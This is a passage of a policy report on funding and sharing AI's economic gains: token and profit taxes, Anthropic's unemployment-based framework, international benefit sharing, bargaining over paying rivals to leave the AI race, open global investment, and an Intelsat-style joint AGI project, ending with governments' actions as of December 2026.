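Companies can also avoid the token tax by running an open-weight model on their own machines, which leaves no bill to tax. A high rate would push more companies to do this, so the rate probably has to stay low. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would show who could run such models but not how much work the models did.

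Governments could instead tax the computing itself. Irwin and colleagues accept that this may be easier to audit, but object that revenue would halve if a developer found a way to do the same work with half the computing. Their own tax is a percentage of the price, so its revenue would also halve if competition made the developer pass the whole saving on to customers.

The United States might retaliate against countries that tax its AI companies. It threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and Canada dropped its own digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues reply that a group of countries acting together, like the European Union, would be harder to threaten. A small country would benefit only if it could join such a group. As of December 2026, the token tax was still a research proposal.

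### Higher taxes on profits and capital gains

Most governments already tax profits and capital gains, so these taxes need no new institution. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, but proposed no rates.

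A tax on profits raises little money from AI companies while they are expanding fast. American companies can deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. A company that earns $50 billion before equipment costs and spends $50 billion on chips may therefore have no taxable profit, however valuable it has become. It will pay more when it stops expanding. Companies can also deduct past losses from later profits, so Anthropic's early losses could reduce its future tax bills.

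A capital gains tax has a different delay, because owners pay only when they sell. If a founder's shares rise by $100 billion and the founder sells $1 billion of them, a top federal rate of 23.8 per cent raises at most $238 million. The founder can borrow against the remaining shares to pay for almost anything. Under American law, heirs who inherit the shares owe no capital gains tax on the increase during the founder's lifetime, although there may be estate tax. A higher rate gives owners more reason not to sell, so it would work much better if the government also taxed gains at death.

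Companies can avoid a profits tax by moving their profits to low-tax countries. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinationals do this by transferring ownership of software and other digital assets to subsidiaries there, which then receive the profits. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15 per cent to discourage this, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. The American government could still tighten its own rules, since the biggest AI companies and most of their managers are in the United States.

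A tax on economic rent, the profit beyond what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, would do less harm to investment than a general tax on profits. Suppose a company invests $100 billion and earns $30 billion a year, and its investors need $8 billion a year to make this worthwhile. A 50 per cent tax on the extra $22 billion raises $11 billion and leaves investors with $19 billion, more than twice what they needed. Norway uses a similar approach with oil. AI is harder to tax this way because investors back many companies that fail, so some of the $22 billion may be compensation for that risk. The government could allow for this by sharing losses as well as profits.

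Anthropic's policy framework recommends different measures for different levels of American unemployment, and does not yet recommend new taxes. At about 5 per cent, it favours retraining and letting more people use investment accounts like the new Trump Accounts. According to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025), the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American born from 2025 to 2028 and invests it in the stock market. At 7 per cent annual growth, that would be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18, but it would not help a parent who loses a job now.

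Anthropic recommends expanding unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10 per cent, and turning to new taxes, public wealth funds and shared ownership only if it reaches unprecedented levels. The company says it is willing to help pay for its proposals, and has pledged $350 million for research and fellowships, equal to about two days of its current revenue. The tax ideas were still recommendations in December 2026.

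Workers may have less bargaining power by the time unemployment is that high, which could make a tax harder to pass. A government could avoid this by passing the tax now and having it take effect later. For example, the tax on AI profits could rise by one percentage point each time the labour share falls by one point. Companies would pay nothing if AI did not reduce wages, so they would have less reason to oppose the tax today. A later government could repeal it, but the owners would have to win a vote to stop the tax, which is usually harder than preventing one from passing.

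## Shared access and joint projects between countries

A tax or a public fund in the United States would mostly help Americans. A country with no frontier AI companies to tax has to persuade others to share, for example by selling it AI cheaply, sending it chips or money, or letting it own part of the business.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and the money AI earns. They also describe three motives for sharing. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want technological self-determination, meaning that a country can develop, adopt and regulate technology as its people see fit. Governments may also have strategic aims, such as winning allies, opening markets for their companies or getting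 other countries to accept safety rules.

These motives can conflict. Cheap subscriptions to an American model might help Kenya's economy a lot but make the country more dependent on the United States. A data centre in Nairobi would make Kenya more independent but might help fewer people for the same money. An American official with strategic aims may even prefer Kenya to be dependent.

There is also a moral case for sharing. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They compare obstetric forceps with the three-point seat belt. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed the forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, even though they made difficult births much safer. In 1959, Volvo let every carmaker use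 its seat belt without paying royalties. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, and they accept that it loses force once people's basic needs are met. That argument therefore supports sharing a medical tool more strongly than sharing AI profits in general.

### Chips, skills and data

Governments could pool money for a shared data centre or give chosen developers cloud credits. Credits are simpler, because the recipient doesn't have to buy or maintain hardware. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million pays for about 5,700 of them for a year, which is about 0.5 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Universities could use that much computing power to adapt open-weight models to local languages, but nobody could train a competitive frontier model with it.

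Recipient countries also need skilled people, and those people need reasons to stay. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A training programme without local jobs might therefore mostly supply staff to companies abroad. Data is easier to share. The AI company Cohere's Aya project collected text in dozens of neglected languages and made it public. Countries could also put data into a trust that licenses it to developers in return for part of their revenue. Details of how to train the best models are much harder to get, because companies guard them closely.

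Each of these resources is of limited use without the others. A centre with 1,000 chips but only enough engineers to use 300 of them gains nothing from another 1,000. Donors should therefore find out what is in shortest supply before they send anything. Helping a country make its own advanced chips is rarely realistic, but the country might be able to package chips or run data centres.

### Access to finished models

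Sharing access is usually cheaper, since the developer has already paid for training. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does. If a light user costs $3 a month to serve, a price of $4 in Ethiopia earns $1 from someone who would never pay $20. But heavy users may cost far more than $4, and customers in rich countries could pretend to be in Ethiopia. Dennis and colleagues doubt that such price cuts would go far.

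Donors could pay for access instead, as they do for vaccines through the international fund Gavi. They could also promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. For example, a donor might offer $2 for each of the first 10 million farmers who use a crop-disease adviser that passes an independent test. This would cost at most $20 million, and nothing if no company built the adviser.

Open-weight models have made part of this unnecessary, at least for people with an internet connection, a suitable phone and reliable electricity. In its July preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) adds data, skills and institutions to these requirements, and concludes that access to AI tools "alone does not produce equal benefit". Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with digital infrastructure and with applications for health, farming and education. This seems sensible,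 since a village can use electricity and broadband even if AI proves disappointing.

Money replaces a lost salary, unlike chips or subscriptions, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Besides voluntary pledges such as the Windfall Clause, Dennis and colleagues discuss larger foreign-aid budgets and a global fund that would own AI shares and distribute the dividends. The record of foreign aid is discouraging, however, as only five of 31 OECD countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

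### Paying a rival to leave the race

The leading country could also attach conditions to sharing. It might offer another country cheap access to AI if that country adopts common safety rules, or a share of the profits if it stops trying to build the most advanced AI itself. Both sides could gain, so the leader would not have to act out of generosity. But a rival would have to give up its programme before knowing whether the leader will pay.

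Suppose winning the race is worth 100. A rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning and would have to spend 2 to compete, so it expects to gain 8. The leader offers it 15 to stop. If the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader will keep its word, the offer is worth 7.5, and the rival is slightly better off racing. At 80 per cent, the offer is worth 12, and the rival should accept. The two choices are worth the same at about 53 per cent (8 ÷ 15).

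The leader must also gain from the deal. It has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so if its own costs are small it expects about 90 from racing. It would therefore pay the rival at most 10 to stop, not 15. Now suppose the race brings a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that destroys the prize for both, and that this risk disappears if the rival stops. The leader then expects only 81 from racing and would pay up to 19. The rival expects 7 and will accept 15 if it thinks it has at least a 47 per cent chance of being paid. Governments are therefore much more likely to reach a deal if both believe the race is dangerous.

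A close rival would also need a larger payment to stop racing. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, the rival in the first example has an expected payoff of 18 from racing, so it would refuse an offer of 15 even if payment were certain. Paying China to stop would therefore be very expensive, while paying countries that have barely started would be cheap.

### Making the promise believable

Other governments have good reason to doubt an American promise of access because the United States made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. A country with a lead like the one in RAND's model might also have little to fear from breaking that promise. The most useful assurances therefore give the recipient something valuable before anyone knows who has won.

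The leader could put money in escrow with a neutral third party, which pays it out when the rival meets the conditions. In the first example, suppose the leader puts 6 of the promised 15 in escrow and the rival still sees only a 50 per cent chance of getting the other 9. The offer is now worth 10.5 instead of 7.5, so the rival accepts. The money has to be somewhere the leader cannot reach, because governments can freeze foreign assets, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The leader also needs the money up front, but most of the profits from AI may come later.

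Shares avoid this timing problem because their value rises as the company succeeds. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, adds that influential people in many countries who own shares will have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. This protection is weaker if a government takes only foreigners' shares, since American investors might even gain from that.

Data centres on the recipient's soil give it something to seize if the leader breaks the agreement, though the chips would soon be obsolete and might be of little use without the model's weights. Bostrom also describes a shared lock, in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending a coded message. If nine countries hold keys and the machines need six messages, it takes at least four countries to stop them. This would give the smaller partners real power but also create a new way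 to cut off every hospital and bank that relied on the machines.

A treaty makes a broken promise more embarrassing and can set penalties in advance, but no court can force a powerful country to pay them. The treaty would work better if the rival were paid in stages and closed one part of its programme after each payment. If the payments stopped, the rival could restart its programme, although many of its researchers might have left by then.

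None of these measures would guarantee that a promise is kept, but the rival in the first example needed only slightly better than even odds that it would be. Escrow, shares and staged payments together might well be enough for a modest deal. They would be much less convincing to a government that thought losing the race would threaten its survival.

### A company that anyone can invest in

Countries could also own the most advanced AI together from the start. The main proposals differ in who owns the project, who votes and who gets the gains:

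| Model | Owners | Votes | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project, like the Manhattan Project | One government | That government | Whoever it chooses |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Member governments | Member governments | Whatever the members agree |
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments and companies, mostly American | Governments, by size of stake | Investors, plus 10% for countries that obey the rules |
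| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, by class of share | Shareholders, and governments through tax |

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere can buy their shares. The host country still regulates safety, but it promises not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or make foreigners sell. Bostrom considers this practical because it is close to how the industry already works. Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded in 2025, and Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public.

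A company can have many owners and still be controlled by a few of them. Bostrom suggests several classes of share, with the same right to profits but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, though he stresses that these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the company issues 900 million one-vote shares, 90 million ten-vote shares and 10 million thousand-vote shares. Holders of the thousand-vote shares get 1 per cent of the profits and about 85 per cent of the votes. Ordinary investors, who hold the one-vote shares, own 90 per cent of all shares but have less than 8 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders and governments would have strong reasons to keep the votes for themselves.

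Bostrom argues that the model would still be fairer than an American government project. If all Americans had equal stakes in such a project and nobody else had any, the worldwide Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. This comparison assumes that foreigners get nothing from the American project. If the project gave 6 per cent of its gains to the rest of the world, spread equally, its coefficient would also be about 0.90. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that governments would tax the companies' profits and spend some of the money on people who own no shares.

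A bigger problem is that countries have to pay for the shares. If AI took a quarter of the Philippines' $40 billion a year in outsourcing revenue, the country would need $200 billion of shares, roughly two-fifths of its yearly output, to replace the lost income at a payout of 5 per cent a year. Buying $20 billion of shares today would be enough if they later rose tenfold, but a government with urgent bills can hardly bet that much on one industry. Bostrom hopes that charities and public funds will buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

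The model also does little for a country that fears for its security. A Chinese investment fund could own a large stake in an American company and still lose access to the company's AI. Bostrom accepts that rivals would keep their own AI programmes, though perhaps smaller or less urgent ones.

### What Intelsat did

Intelsat was an organisation through which governments jointly owned a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, cites it as evidence that countries can share a technology that has great commercial and strategic value.

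The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone, but President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little reason to serve poor countries. In 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law, the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered the world.

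Members invested money and received satellite service, a financial return and free access to the technology. They voted in proportion to their expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at first, and the interim agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so the United States needed the support of at least one European country. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

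The Americans accepted a smaller later role in Intelsat in return for a quick start. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped their votes at 40 per cent and took management of the network away from the American company that had run it. Intelsat also had to charge the same prices everywhere, so developing countries benefited when competition pushed prices down in rich ones. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, by which time the Cold War was over and rich countries had other satellites and fibre-optic cables.

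### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note by MacAskill, proposes a detailed plan based on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as would otherwise happen. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. China could join later.

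The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be set aside for all countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals. A country outside the project could follow the rules by not attacking members and not training large models without permission. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

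If the project made $1 trillion a year and paid it all out, the reserved 10 per cent would be worth $100 billion. The plan divides half of this equally between countries and half by population. If 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified, a country of 55 million people would get about $11 a person, and a country of 100,000 people about $2,600. The United States, which would provide 52 per cent of the investment, would get about $1,500 a person. The plan would give most people in poorer countries some income, but far too little to replace wages.

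The allies' power is also less secure than it looks. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need many other shareholders' support, since all nine founders together have only 67 per cent. But shares owned by companies and individuals carry no votes. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares were counted, the United States alone would have 67.5 per cent of the votes (52 ÷ 77). Only the requirement for the founders' agreement would then prevent it from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty at the end of the note omits that requirement.

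The plan has physical safeguards as well. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. This would make it harder for the United States to take sole control of the project. But if each founder could use its switch alone, any of nine governments, rather than just one, could cut off a firm that relied on the project.

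### How far AI resembles satellites

Some American allies have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites in 1964. The United States led in satellites then and needed other countries mainly for radio frequencies and ground stations. For AI, it depends on the Netherlands for chip-making machines and on Taiwan for making the chips.

In other ways, AI is much harder to share. Intelsat could give its members technical information without much danger, but if a member of a joint AGI project leaked the technology, it could help someone make a biological weapon. The United States might also be reluctant to share technology that could decide a war. And private companies now own most of the chips and models, so a joint project would have to win over investors who expect to make a fortune without it.

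The biggest difference between Intelsat and an AI project is competition. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade, and its Soviet rival stayed small. An AI project would have Chinese competitors only months behind. To address this, countries would be asked under the plan not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Colossus 2 could reach that limit in less than a month, while China's Horinger site would need about a year. Inspectors could probably monitor the few sites large enough to reach the limit, but only if China let them in.

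Intelsat is therefore good evidence that the United States will share ownership of an important technology when it expects to gain, but much weaker evidence that it would share one it considered essential to its military power. Forethought tentatively considers a joint project desirable and feasible, and also argues that governments should have a plan ready in case a crisis suddenly makes them want such a project. The second argument seems the better reason to work out the details now.

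### What governments had delivered by December 2026

So far, governments have issued many more declarations about sharing AI than they have built shared computers. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and invited all 193 member states. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the meeting ended with a call for inclusive governance and a smaller digital divide. It seems to have produced no new funding.

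The scientific panel's report gave the meeting evidence but no policy to vote on. At its launch, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, according to a United Nations transcript. Guterres promised that he would "soon" propose ways to help countries build capacity. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate ends with that meeting.

The United States and China are building separate groups. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. China also published a plan for cooperation in eight areas and a collection of AI projects covering more than 20 countries. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and had 24 signatories after its June summit. Tanner and colleagues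 report that the State Department then invited bids for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each. The grants will fund a system to track and speed up shipments, starting with a pilot in Panama, rather than access to AI.

Governments have promised very little money specifically for sharing AI. Dennis and colleagues list an American pledge of $100 million for developing countries and another $100 million for Africa from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners. Together these equal about 0.025 per cent of what the five largest American cloud companies are expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. Between January 2020 and September 2023, America's export bank approved nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI, enough to rent about 450 H100 chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour. Companies have announced larger investments,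 such as a $1 billion digital programme in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42, but they expect a return.

Free downloads of Chinese models have probably given more people access to advanced AI than any of these programmes has, but no treaty guarantees that the downloads will continue.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a useful forum for this because the United States and China both belong to it. But the compact is still a proposal, and is mostly about keeping AI under human control. It would help countries without frontier AI much more if "beneficial use" came to include money,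 chips or guaranteed access.

### Misuse, dependence and faster racing

Wider access can give more people dangerous tools. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries, is a common model for sharing AI. But civilian nuclear technology can also be used for weapons, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. To reduce this risk with AI, a cloud company can check whether a customer is training a dangerous model on donated compute, and a developer can offer a model online without releasing its weights. Donors can also share narrow tools, such as software that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network.

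Most of these safeguards make dependence worse because they leave the supplier in control. A country that closes its own AI programme in return for access, and then loses that access, is worse off than if it had never received the offer. The terms of access may also bar it from developing competing models or using another company's cloud. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), published with the Global South Alliance, calls instead for an approach to AI led by the global south.

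The sensible compromise is to match the controls on a model to the danger it poses. A model that gives farming advice can be free to download, so nobody can later withdraw access to it. For more dangerous models, a supplier could leave a copy with a neutral country, which would run it for the recipient if the supplier withdrew the service. If the supplier's government refused to allow this, its promise of lasting access would be hard to believe.

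Sharing could also speed up the race it is meant to stop. In the earlier example, if donated chips raised the rival's chance of winning from 10 to 15 per cent, the rival would expect 13 from racing. It would then accept an offer of 15 only if it were at least 87 per cent sure of receiving it. Money for schools or access to finished medical tools would do less to speed up the race. The leader should therefore share those first, and share chips or training methods only with countries that accept inspections.

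Paying countries to give up their AI programmes might also encourage a government with no serious programme to announce one and wait for an offer. Forethought's plan reduces this temptation, because every country that follows the rules gets part of the reserved 10 per cent, whether or not it ever threatened to race. A share of this reserve might be enough to keep a small country from starting a programme. But China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would get less than 1 per cent of the project's profits this way, and it would want far more to give up its own programme.
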